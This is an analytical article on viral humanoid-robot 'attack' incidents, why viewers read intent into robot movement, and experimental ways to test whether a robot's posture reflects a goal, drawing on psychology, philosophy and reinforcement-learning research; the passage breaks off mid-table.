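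*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) gives the most complete account. The robot was performing a martial-arts show. People program the moves for such shows in advance. A crowd had gathered, and the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick. Lim adds that such robots are still poor at recognising sudden changes around them. In March, another G1 had injured a child at a festival in Shanxi by swinging its arm during a dance.

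Preparing such a routine can still involve reinforcement learning. 1X, which makes the humanoid NEO, describes training a motion tracker on a single recording, such as a dance. If the G1 worked this way, a person supplied the kick and the robot learned through training to keep its balance while performing it. Nothing in that process would have given the robot the audience's location.

Unitree trained a model on a large collection of stunts and then refined it for the 2026 Spring Festival Gala in Beijing, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves*. The article calls the performance fully autonomous, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the robots chose their moves, because a robot can perform a prepared routine without a remote operator.

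Lim's figure of about 100 newtons for the force of a G1's kick seems too low. Lim compares the kick to the impact of a 10 kg object, but 100 newtons is roughly the weight of such an object at rest. A foot with 60 joules of kinetic energy that stops within 5 centimetres exerts an average of 1,200 newtons. The lower figure may come from confusing force with the robot's joint torque, which Τα Νέα gives as over 100 newton-metres.

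*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) opens by saying that engineers claimed the robot had functioned "as intended". The article names no engineer and doesn't return to the claim. Even if the robot performed the spinning kick as intended, the show could still have been badly planned, since someone had let children stand within the robot's reach.

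A routine can also go wrong before the robot reaches anyone. In May 2026 a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang tripped and fell within seconds, then began kicking as the other performers backed away. NDTV says the number of people had confused the robot, but cites no source. The robot might have been continuing its kung-fu routine on the ground or trying to get up.

Dunya News' *Humanoid robot's martial arts display goes viral in Indonesia* (2026) reports that in July 2026 office workers thought a robot performing combat moves had malfunctioned. Officials later said that someone had programmed the display to test how the robot would respond in an emergency. If the display was programmed, the workers made the opposite mistake and took a planned performance for a malfunction. The article names neither the officials nor the project, and the stated purpose is odd because a robot performing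 programmed moves isn't responding to anything. Perhaps the test was of the staff's response, or the purpose was publicity. The claim that the scene was staged is therefore more credible than the reason given for it.

### The kick in Shaoxing

On 7 September 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand in Shaoxing, in eastern China. Organiser's *Humanoid robot’s attack-like moves spark safety concerns in China* (2026) ran under a headline saying the robot attacked its own engineer. According to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026), the video shows the engineer starting the program and, a few seconds later, the robot moving quickly towards him and kicking the control away. He dodges another movement and picks the control up, and the robot ends with something like a martial-arts bow. Khaama Press puts the dodge before the kick.

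Reports conflict on who made the robot. The Greek news site iefimerida calls it a Unitree robot. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) says that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it, and that it seemed to malfunction when it was supposed to mimic human movements. The researchers might have used a Unitree body, but neither report mentions this.

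The reports also disagree about the cause. In *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), the Russian state broadcaster's RT en Español says the developers, whom it doesn't name, blamed either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. Khaama Press says the developers had announced no cause. Libero's *Robot sferra un calcio a un ingegnere durante un collaudo in Cina* describes preset movements, yet blames a wrong response to a command, a balance error or a fault in mapping the surroundings, and names no expert for any of these. The Bulgarian site Таралеж thinks it more likely that the kick was preprogrammed and the person was too close, and reports that the robot continued its routine after the hit.

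The uninterrupted routine and the bow favour this last explanation. A robot correcting a false balance error would probably stagger or flail, as the hanging robots did, rather than bow. But a sensor fault could also have contributed. If the robot misjudged its heading, it could have performed each move correctly while facing the wrong way. At a distance of 1 metre, a 20-degree error shifts the end of a kick by about 35 centimetres, enough to hit someone who thought he was standing to one side.

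### A foot mistaken for a ball

Upworthy's *People cheered a robot playing soccer* describes a small football-playing robot that seemed to attack a man who had reached for its ball. A handler pulled the robot away. The article calls the robot aggressive and says it almost raised its hand to hit the man, and one viewer wrote that the "bot was pissed". The person who posted the clip said the robot had confused the man's foot with the ball.

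This would be a perception error, with nothing wrong in the kick itself. A football robot usually estimates the ball's position from camera images. If the software places the ball at someone's foot, the robot walks to the foot and kicks. The raised arm could have helped the robot balance on one leg. Alternatively, the robot may have identified the ball correctly, and the man's foot was next to it. Images from the robot's camera, with the ball's estimated position marked, would show which happened, but the only public explanation is a caption.

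### The cases compared

None of the reports on these incidents includes a robot's program or a record of its commands, so confidence in each cause below is moderate at most.

| Case | First public reading | Best-supported cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 tethered by its head, May 2025 | A killer robot going rogue | Balance controller upset by the tether | Weak: a YouTube channel's conjecture, later repeated as fact |
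| REK's robot, July 2025 | A robot that had lost its mind or wanted to escape | Full-body policy running with the feet off the ground | Moderate: the handler's own explanation fits the physics |
| G1 copying a man's kick, December 2025 | A robot injuring its operator | Copied movement, with the man in front of the robot | Moderate to weak: one brief report |
| Optimus fall in Miami, December 2025 | A remote operator taking off a headset | Unsettled, though remote operation is plausible | Weak: the look of the gesture |
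| G1 that hit a man's nose, early 2026 | Demonic flailing | A policy trying to stand up or still trying to balance | Weak to moderate: an outsider's explanation and similar videos |
| Child kicked in Xinjiang, June 2026 | A robot that knew what it was doing | Preset kick with a child within reach | Moderate: video and reports agree, but the show's organisers are silent |
| Indonesian office, July 2026 | A malfunction | Programmed display | Weak: unnamed officials in one report |
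| Shaoxing, September 2026 | An attack on an engineer | Preset routine performed too close to him, perhaps facing the wrong way | Moderate to weak: the video fits, but reports conflict |
| Football robot, year not given | Anger at a man who took the ball | Foot mistaken for the ball | Weak: a caption on the clip |

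## Why people see intent in robot movement

Viewers of these clips wrote that a robot was angry or knew exactly what it was doing. People also describe much simpler moving objects this way. A shape on a screen can seem to want something if it starts moving without a push, or if it changes direction as if responding to another shape. A humanoid does both almost constantly, and its body can also make gestures that viewers recognize from people.

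### Shapes that hide and chase

Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes two nearly identical animations. In the first, a red circle hits a green one, which then moves off. In the second, the green circle moves away just before the red one reaches it, and the red circle seems to want to catch the green one, which seems to want to escape.

Heider and Simmel (1944) used a longer scene in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. They made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door, and showed it to three groups of female students.

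The first group, 34 women, only had to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, though two saw birds. The exception wrote almost entirely in geometric terms, but near the end she called the large triangle "he".

The second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons. Of these, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 27 called the disc frightened, shy, timid or the like. When the disc entered the rectangle during the triangles' fight, 33 said it was hiding, seeking protection or something similar. The instructions encouraged such answers, so the first group is better evidence of what people see unprompted. Fourteen women in that group gave a cause for the disc's entry, and 11 of them said the disc was hiding or running for shelter.

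Heider and Simmel showed people an animated film of moving geometric shapes. They concluded that "we cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves" and that viewers infer it from the surrounding events. A plain disc that crosses a line during a fight seems to be hiding, but the same movement could mean something else in another scene.

The third group, 44 women, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. Viewers tend to treat whichever shape moves first as the cause, so a blow from the large triangle now looked like a blow from the small one. In one scene, almost everyone who watched the film forwards saw the large triangle chasing the other two shapes. Of the women who watched it backwards, four saw the smaller shapes chasing the large triangle and five saw it leading them.

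The same effect could make it matter where an online clip starts. If a video of the performance in Xinjiang begins as the boy leans in, the kick looks like a response to him. Footage from a minute earlier would probably show the robot already kicking at the air.

Heider and Simmel arranged their film to suggest a fight and a chase, and *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many later researchers reused it. The experiment shows how readily people find a story in movements designed to suggest one, but it is weaker evidence about movements like Omni's, which nobody arranged for an audience.

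Later work measured more precisely what makes a movement look like pursuit. In *The Psychophysics of Chasing*, Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) showed people several moving shapes, one of which, the "wolf", might be following another, the "sheep". They varied how far the wolf could stray from a direct course, which they called chasing subtlety. At 0 degrees, the wolf always headed straight for the sheep, while at 60 degrees it could head up to 60 degrees to either side.

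People became worse at noticing the chase as the wolf was allowed to deviate further from a direct path to the sheep, even though it was still closing in. If the wolf's headings are spread evenly up to a maximum deviation of θ radians on either side, an average of sin θ/θ of its speed carries it towards the sheep. That is 95 per cent for a maximum of 30 degrees, 83 per cent for 60 and 64 per cent for 90. A wolf with a 60-degree maximum therefore pursues efficiently but can be hard to notice. In another task, where people steered the sheep themselves, the wolf was most dangerous at such intermediate angles.

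The reverse mistake, seeing pursuit where there is none, is more relevant to robots. *The Wolfpack Effect* (Gao, McCarthy and Scholl, 2010) showed people arrow-like shapes that moved at random but always pointed at a disc. The shapes seemed to be chasing it. A humanoid has a clear front, so if it happens to face someone while it kicks or stumbles, it may seem to be targeting that person. The robot in Shaoxing was facing an engineer when it kicked, which may have contributed to the headlines about an attack.

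People often describe moving shapes in emotional terms. In *Social and Perceptual Attributions Derived from Moving Shapes*, participants labelled short animations, and a computer analysis compared the meanings of their labels. Emotional stories stood out most, with negative emotion and avoidance at the centre of the network. The labels matched a model based on emotion better than one based on mental states such as beliefs. If the same holds for robots, it would help explain why "shy" and "flinches in fear" are popular descriptions of them.

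### Two wires that look like fear or aggression

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg used thought experiments about small vehicles to describe how simple machinery could produce behaviour of this kind. One of the simplest vehicles has a light sensor at each front corner and a motor on each rear wheel. The more light a sensor receives, the faster it drives the motor connected to it.

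In one version, which Braitenberg called a coward, the left sensor is wired to the left motor and the right sensor to the right motor. If a lamp is ahead and to the right, the right sensor is closer to it, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, away from the lamp. As the vehicle gets further away, both sensors receive less light and it slows down.

In the other version, the wires cross, so the right sensor drives the left wheel. That wheel turns faster and swings the vehicle towards the lamp. Both sensor readings rise as the vehicle approaches, so it speeds up until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg called this vehicle aggressive.

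With invented numbers, suppose the right sensor reads 0.8 and the left 0.6, each wheel's speed is half its sensor's reading in metres a second, and the wheels are 0.2 metres apart. The turning rate is the difference between the wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels, or 0.10/0.2 = 0.5 radians a second:

| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
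| Same side | 0.30 m/s | 0.40 m/s | Turns left, away from the lamp, at 29 degrees a second | Fear |
| Crossed | 0.40 m/s | 0.30 m/s | Turns right, towards the lamp, at 29 degrees a second | Aggression |

Both vehicles have the same sensors, motors and forward speed. Neither has a memory of the lamp or a representation of how far away it is. If the lamp is exactly in front of the "coward", both wheels turn at the same speed and the vehicle drives straight into the lamp, which is hard to explain as fear.

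Braitenberg called his general lesson the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. It is fairly easy to build a mechanism and see what it does, but much harder to work out the mechanism from its behaviour alone. People who try tend to imagine something too complicated. A robot's learned policy is much more complicated than two wires, but someone watching the robot move faces the same difficulty.

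The vehicles have a sensor for the object they seem to fear or attack, and moving the lamp changes their behaviour. Omni's running policy apparently had no such sensor, so even the two-wire coward can more accurately be said to avoid something than the robot that seemed to hide from the crowd.

### What a humanlike body adds

Heider and Simmel's disc looked shy because of what was happening around it, but little threatened Omni as it ran down a track. Omni probably looked shy because people recognise hands in front of a face as a gesture, although no experiment described here tests that gesture on a running robot.

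The evidence is better for the effect of a humanlike body in general. Across seven studies in *Spontaneous Perspective Taking Toward Robots* (2022), Zhao and Malle examined whether people take a robot's point of view. For instance, a figure that looks like a 6 from one side of a table looks like a 9 from the other. People sometimes took a robot's view without being asked, especially if the robot looked very human. They did so even for humanlike figures that obviously had no mind, so the body's appearance was apparently enough to produce a social reaction.

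Brain research also supports this, though less directly. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) describes experiments in which people watched mouth movements by humans, monkeys and dogs. The same brain areas responded to all three, but most strongly to humans and least to dogs. Thellman and colleagues suggest that people might therefore find a humanlike robot easier to understand than, say, an autonomous lawnmower. This ease can mislead people when they watch a robot like Omni, because its arms resemble a person's but may be in a given position for quite different reasons.

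### How people explain what a robot does

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means relying on how the system was built to work, as drivers do when they expect the brake pedal to slow the car. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Han took the design stance towards Omni in the account of hot shoulder joints. The commenters who called the robot embarrassed at least used the language of the intentional stance.

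*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) measured which explanations people prefer for the behavior of iCub, a child-sized humanoid. The study used 34 short picture stories about the robot, each with three photographs and two explanations, one mechanical (such as a calibration) and one mental (such as curiosity). The 106 participants rated the explanations by moving a slider from 0 for fully mechanical to 100 for fully mental.

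The average rating was 40.73, slightly towards the mechanical side. But the story averages ranged from 10 to 78, so ratings depended heavily on the situation. People also tended to move the slider close to one end or the other. One story had an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 42, close to the largest possible value, 50, and well above the 29 expected from evenly spread ratings. An average near the middle can therefore come from two groups who read the same pictures in opposite ways.

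In the published scores, the 11 stories with one person beside the robot average 54, compared with 35 for those listed as having no person. The six highest-scoring stories all include exactly one person. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between social and solitary scenes, but they tested whether answers to similar stories rose and fell together, not whether the average scores differed. The person's presence may not be the cause, because the stories also varied in what the robot did, and the two with two people average only 29. If it is the cause, a stumble beside a handler would look more deliberate than the same stumble in an empty room.

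The questionnaire is of limited use for judging a viral clip. It uses still photographs of a robot that only grasps, points, looks or turns its head. Participants also had to rate every story on a slider between two supplied explanations, so someone who would never have mentioned curiosity might still have moved the slider towards it.

Researchers later used Marchesi and colleagues' questionnaire to help separate the effects of a robot's behaviour from those of its appearance. The American Psychological Association's *Human-like robots may be perceived as having mental states* describes three experiments with 119 participants, who became more likely to see iCub as acting on its own beliefs and desires when it seemed to engage with them and show emotions. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind of its own* describes the contrasting version, in which the same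 robot beeped like a car's parking sensor, did not interact with people and could not make eye contact. A human shape alone therefore doesn't determine how people explain a robot's behaviour. But because the sounds, eye contact and interaction all changed together, the comparison can't show which had the most effect.

Thellman and colleagues compared a robot with a person. They gave 90 university students photographs of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a woman for 47 students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated eight behaviours, including mopping the floor, burning a cake and lying about having cooked dinner, on a scale from 1 to 7.

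On average, the students rated the woman's behaviour 4.14 for how intentional it was and the robot's 4.16. They thought the woman had somewhat more control over what she did (4.61 against 4.08). They also judged how plausible various causes were, such as a goal, a personality trait or an uncontrollable event. Their judgements did not differ significantly between woman and robot in 46 of 58 comparisons, although seven causes and eight behaviours would make only 56.

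The paper's findings on accidents are the most relevant to robots that kick people, but they are reported inconsistently. According to the results section, students rated three of the four negative behaviours as less intentional when the robot did them than when the woman did. According to the discussion, they rated them as more intentional. The other numbers support the discussion. The positive half of the behaviours averaged 5.40 for the woman and 5.00 for the robot, so the overall averages imply averages of about 2.9 for her and 3.3 for the robot on the negative half. The students also found a conscious goal a more plausible cause when the robot broke a glass (2.5 against 1.6 for the woman) or burned the cake (2.3 against 1.4).

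These ratings are still low, so the students mostly regarded the robot's accidents as accidents, though they seemed slightly less sure than they were for the woman. They may have seen the robot as more malicious, which Thellman and colleagues consider. Or they may have thought that a machine does whatever someone programmed it to do, so even a broken glass might be planned. We can't tell which from a single rating of "intentional".

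The descriptions also included some interpretation, since students read that Ellis "lies" or "is frustrated" before they rated anything. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle (2019) instead studied the explanations people give. People used the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, including beliefs and desires, but in somewhat different proportions.

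*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 studies. In general, people attributed mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans, and socially interactive behaviour affected the size of the gaps. The review also found that people's questionnaire answers sometimes conflict with evidence from their behaviour or brain activity. This makes it hard to tell from a comment under a robot video what the commenter thinks the robot is.

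### Whether people believe what they say

Someone can describe a machine's feelings without believing it has any. In an example from Thellman and colleagues, viewers understand that Donald Duck is angry because two chipmunks are after his pancakes, but they don't have to believe that he exists.

In *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents* (2023), Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer argue that people treat a social robot much as an audience treats a puppet. People can pay attention to the machine itself or to the character it depicts. Someone who greets the robot is playing along with the character and can still know that an engineer will switch the machine off later. On this account, someone can call a robot shy without being confused about what it is.

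One of the replies published with the article, *People Treat Social Robots as Real Social Agents* (2023), argues that when people face a body that moves and talks, they respond to it as a real agent with a mind, not as a depiction. Malle and Zhao (2023) object in *The Now and Future of Social Robots as Depictions* that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are depictions and sometimes that people think of them as depictions. Either claim could be true without the other.

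In Zhao and Malle's earlier experiments, people took the viewpoint of humanlike figures without being invited to pretend, which counts against the idea that people always choose to play along. But an automatic reaction like this doesn't establish that people sincerely think the robot has a mind. People also duck when something flies towards the camera in a film, even though they know nothing can hit them.

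Another reason Omni fits the depiction account awkwardly is that, according to X-Humanoid, nobody designed its posture. A puppet depicts a character because someone made it to do so, and in that sense the robot wasn't depicting a shy runner. Viewers supplied the character themselves, perhaps in the way people see a face in a cloud, though they may still have been joking.

One way to tell whether someone is speaking figuratively about a robot is to ask what they expect it to do next. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, distinguishes saying that a robot vacuum cleaner "wants to go to the kitchen" from assuming that it will act rationally on its beliefs and desires. Someone who really expected Omni to behave shyly would predict that its hands would rise further as cameras came closer and drop once the stadium was empty. Probably few of the people who shared the hashtag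 would have predicted this.

Interpreting a robot's movement as an attack can lead people to mispredict what it will do next. They may expect the robot to follow when they retreat, or to calm down once they let go of whatever seems to have provoked it. If the robot is performing a preset routine, it will do neither, and the next kick will come at its programmed time. Someone in the position of the engineer in Shaoxing would be safer predicting the rest of the routine than guessing the robot's mood.

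Alarm is also poor evidence that people think a robot acts with intent. Backing away from a heavy machine with swinging legs is sensible whether people think it is angry, faulty or working as planned. Viewers who called the robots dangerous may have been right about the danger while wrongly assuming a motive, or they may have had no view about motive.

We can't tell from a correct prediction what someone believes about robot minds. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, explains that on Dennett's view two people who attribute the same mental states to a robot will make the same predictions, even if only one of them thinks those states are real. Researchers have to ask separately whether people believe the states are real, and Datteri finds that few have. For the clips of Omni and the kicking robots, the public evidence is mostly comments that journalists chose to quote,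 which can't show how many viewers were joking, frightened or convinced.

An experiment could measure how much of the impression comes from the posture. Researchers could train one robot to run at the same speed with its hands at its waist, its chest or its face, film it from the same angle, and show each viewer only one version. Viewers would first describe the run in their own words, before any question mentioned shyness or fear, and then predict what the robot would do if someone approached. None of the studies described here tested this, because none showed a body in motion. Heider and Simmel used moving shapes, and Marchesi and colleagues and Thellman and colleagues used still images.

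## How to test whether a posture serves a purpose

A posture can be useful without the robot aiming at anything. Omni's raised hands may keep its shoulders cool, and training may have kept the posture for that reason, even if nothing in the robot represents heat, a face or an audience. To test for purpose, researchers have to ask separately what the posture does now, why training kept it, and whether the robot aims at an outcome.

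### What would count as having a goal

Dennett's standard depends only on behaviour. In *True Believers* (1981) he argues that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour in many situations. A chess computer qualifies, because its moves are practically impossible to predict from its circuits but fairly easy to predict by assuming that it wants to win.

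Dennett notes that one could describe a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, but the description adds nothing to what we could already predict. Calling Omni shy has the same weakness, because it doesn't improve on predicting Omni's next stride from its last one.

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor defends the view that beliefs and desires are internal representations that cause behaviour. On this view, a robot has a goal only if something inside it represents an outcome and guides its movements towards it. This is also what intent means in the strict sense. Suppose one robot calculates where a ball will land, and another has stored a suitable arm angle for every sensor reading. If they always move alike, Dennett has no reason to treat them differently, but Fodor does. Behavioural tests can therefore show whether a robot has a goal by Dennett's standard, but Fodor's also requires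 examining the network.

### Traits that come along with something else

Evolutionary biologists have long argued about how to tell a useful trait from a by-product. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin describe the tapering triangular spaces, or spandrels, under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. These spaces result from setting a dome on rounded arches. Artists then decorated them with mosaics, which fit so well that a visitor might think the builders wanted triangles for the pictures.

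Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of the visitor's mistake, inventing a function for each trait without checking whether it was a by-product of something else. They added that a trait's present use doesn't explain its origin. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its small front legs for something, but that wouldn't explain why they became small. Likewise, even if Omni's raised hands might protect its face in a fall, that wouldn't explain why they are raised.

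Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the builders of St Mark's had other ways to fill the corners, so the shape was partly a choice. Similarly, if Omni's hands could have saved as much effort at chest height, low effort alone doesn't explain why they ended up near its face. Engineers can investigate this more easily than biologists, because they can rerun the selection process with one thing changed.

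### Why watching is not enough

More video of Omni would not help much, because many different goals fit the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) put this mathematically in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is about working backwards from behaviour to a reward function. They consider a finite number of states and label the actions so that the observed policy always takes action 1. A list of rewards R, one for each state, makes that policy optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

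(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P₁ and Pₐ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the two actions. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the total future reward expected from each state if the policy continues. The inequality therefore requires that no other action leads, on average, to better states.

A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every behaviour is optimal when nothing is rewarded. If two reward functions meet the condition, so does their sum. For example, if "keep the shoulders cool" and "cover the face" both fit Omni's gait, so does every mixture of the two.

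Ng and Russell assumed the observed system acts optimally. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) dropped that assumption, which made the ambiguity worse. The same behaviour can come from a system that perfectly maximises a reward, one that perfectly minimises the opposite reward, or one that follows fixed rules and has no preferences. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one.

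X-Humanoid's engineers are in a better position than a viewer because they wrote the reward function. But that function only specifies what training scored, and the policy may have learned something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped skilfully over the obstacles but often went past the coin to the end of the level.

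Reaching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward, so nothing in training could distinguish them. In a simulated sprint, raised hands may occur just as consistently with both cool motors and low torque. A tester has to change the conditions to find out which of the two the posture depends on.

### What the policy senses and what it responds to

The easiest test is to list the policy's inputs. If they contain no information about objects near the robot's head, the robot can't be guarding its face from a particular object. X-Humanoid hasn't published this list for Omni. The radar that DoNews mentioned may have given the running policy only a direction and a speed. The engineers would have to check those commands too, because if the navigation software slows the robot near an obstacle, the policy can respond to the obstacle without sensing it.

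A policy without camera input could still learn to protect the robot's head. If engineers had thrown simulated balls at the head during training and penalised every hit, the policy might have learned to run with the robot's hands up all the time. No account of Omni's training mentions this, but we can't rule it out from the list of inputs alone.

A robot also may not use every sensor it has. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an informal report by an engineering student, describes a simulated household robot run by a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The model predicted recorded movements very well, yet the robot mostly jittered in place. The model had learned to continue whatever motion the joint positions indicated, so it couldn't start one. The student's team fixed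 this by hiding the joint positions during part of the training, at first 60 per cent of the time, which forced the model to rely on its images. Before the fix, someone who knew only that the robot had cameras would have overestimated how much its movements depended on what was in front of it.

Researchers can measure this dependence with saliency analysis, which estimates how much each input contributes to a policy's output. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. In a simple version, researchers change one input slightly and record how far the joint targets move. Because inputs have different units, researchers have to scale each change to that input's normal range.

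For a simulated four-legged robot, the most important inputs were the joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the speed and rotation of the body. Policies trained with only these did about as well as those trained with more inputs. These inputs all describe the robot's own body, so a robot can move skilfully without any information about its surroundings. The same analysis on Omni would show whether anything outside its body affects its shoulders.

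If the policy does receive outside information, the next step is to move the supposed threat. Omni could run the same stretch of track at the same commanded speed with a soft ball approaching from the left, from the right, or not at all. Suppose its hand height normally varies from stride to stride with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. With 100 independent strides in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is 2 × √(2/100), or about 0.28 centimetres, so a shift of 1 centimetre would be easy to detect. Successive strides resemble one another, so the test would need more than 100 per condition to reach that precision.

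Comparing the robot's posture in a full stadium and an empty one would test for shyness in the same way, but if the policy receives no camera or microphone input, the posture will almost certainly not differ.

### Retraining with one thing changed

Moving a ball shows what the trained robot responds to. To find out why training kept the posture, engineers need to remove part of the reward and retrain the robot (an ablation). If Omni's reward included a heat term, and the robot held its hands lower when retrained without it, then that term helped keep the hands up.

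If the hands stayed up, heat could still be part of the explanation. A penalty on squared torque discourages many of the same movements as a penalty on heat, so removing only one might change nothing. The engineers would need four versions of the reward: with both penalties, with only the heat penalty, with only the torque penalty and with neither.

Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the random variation during training. If the hands rise in all ten of ten runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that the setup produces raised hands at least 74 per cent of the time (0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05). If they rise in only two, Han's account may explain why raised hands work well enough but not why Omni has them. All ten runs might also share a default pose that starts the arms off in the same direction,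 so some should begin from a different pose.

Training four versions with ten seeds each takes 40 runs. If each run took 18 hours, the time UBTECH gives for training Walker TienKung, all 40 would take 30 days on one graphics card or three days on ten. Omni's training may take longer, but a company that builds racing robots could probably pay for the computing time.

Changing the robot's body tests the physical explanation. In the simplified arm used earlier, halving the arm's mass halves every torque and reduces the heating to a quarter. If heat drove the posture, a robot retrained with light arms should be less likely to fold them. However, lighter arms also do less to offset the rotation of the legs, so this experiment also changes balance. A cleaner test would keep the mass the same and change only how much heat the simulated motors produce for a given torque. That has no effect on the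 mechanics of running, so if a robot retrained this way lowered its hands, heat would be the likely reason. This test works only if heat affects the simulated robot's reward or limits its motors.

The engineers could also make the existing robot run with its arms down and measure its shoulder temperature and speed. That would show whether the posture is useful now but, for the reason Gould and Lewontin gave, couldn't show why it arose.

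### Looking inside the network

A probe is a small model that tries to read some quantity, such as the distance to an object, from a network's internal activity. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activities of the network's units, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to recorded examples. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it. Researchers therefore also change the signal inside the network and see whether the robot's movements change to match.

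In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes could read from the network where the agent would later push the boxes. When they altered those signals, the agent followed the altered plan. This comes close to the strict standard for intent, even though nobody had programmed the agent to plan.

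Trial-and-error training can therefore produce intent. But the Sokoban network performs several rounds of internal computation before each move, and planning ahead helps solve the puzzle. A running policy has only 20 milliseconds per step and would gain little from planning.

Interpretability work on robots has so far dealt with simpler properties. Bear Häon and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), found internal signals linked to ideas such as speed and direction in two robot models. They changed how a simulated arm and a real one moved by strengthening those signals, without retraining the models. But a robot can represent the speed of a movement without representing any outcome.

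The table gives the main results each test could have for Omni:

| Test | One possible result | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| List the inputs | Object positions reach the policy, so it could react to an object if it uses them | No such information arrives, even through commands, so the hands can't be reacting to an object |
| Move an object towards the face | The hands follow it, which makes guarding likely | The hands keep their usual cycle, which leaves only a permanent guard |
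| Retrain without the heat and torque terms | The hands come down, so shoulder effort helped keep them up | The hands stay up, so balance, the default pose or chance is more likely |
| Retrain with other seeds | The hands rise almost every time, so the setup favours the posture | The hands rise in a few runs, so the posture is largely an accident |
| Retrain with cooler simulated motors | The hands come down, which supports Han's explanation | The hands stay up, so something other than heat is enough to keep them there |
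| Probe and alter internal signals | Changing a signal for an approaching object moves the arms, which is evidence of intent | No such signal turns up, which is weak evidence against intent because the probe may have missed it |

### How far one result should move an opinion

Bayes' rule determines how much a result should change someone's confidence. Suppose a viewer gives a 20 per cent chance that Omni's hands guard its face and an 80 per cent chance that their position is a by-product. More footage of the same run should not change those numbers, because both explanations already assume that the hands are up.

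Now suppose someone tries the test with the ball. The likelihoods here are invented. If the robot is guarding its face, there is a 70 per cent chance that its hands follow the ball and a 30 per cent chance that they don't, since the guard might be permanent. If the posture is a by-product, there is a 2 per cent chance that the hands seem to follow the ball by accident. Should the hands ignore the ball, the new probability of guarding is

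(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.98) = 0.07

If they follow it, the probability is (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.02), or about 0.90. A positive result would be much more informative than a negative one. Someone who adds further tests can't simply multiply their likelihoods, because the tests overlap. For example, once the input list shows that the policy is blind, a failure to follow the ball adds almost no information.

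### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea about prediction into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They start with a utility function U, which assigns a score to each outcome, and ask how well one can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues U. For each average score that is attainable, they take the most random policy that attains it. This is the principle of maximum entropy, and it avoids building in assumptions that U doesn't justify. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

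MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the real policy, π′ is one of the maximum-entropy policies, s is what the policy observes, a is the action it takes and n is the number of actions available. The sum runs over the policy's decisions, E is the average over the situations it encounters, and the maximum is over all π′. The term log(1/n) is the score for random guessing, so MEG measures how much better the predictions are than random guessing.

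As an example, suppose a ball comes from the left or the right with equal probability and a robot raises one arm. U is 1 if the arm is on the ball's side and 0 otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, the results are:

| Robot's behaviour | Correct arm | MEG for guarding |
|---|---|---|
| Always raises the arm on the ball's side | 100% | 1 bit |
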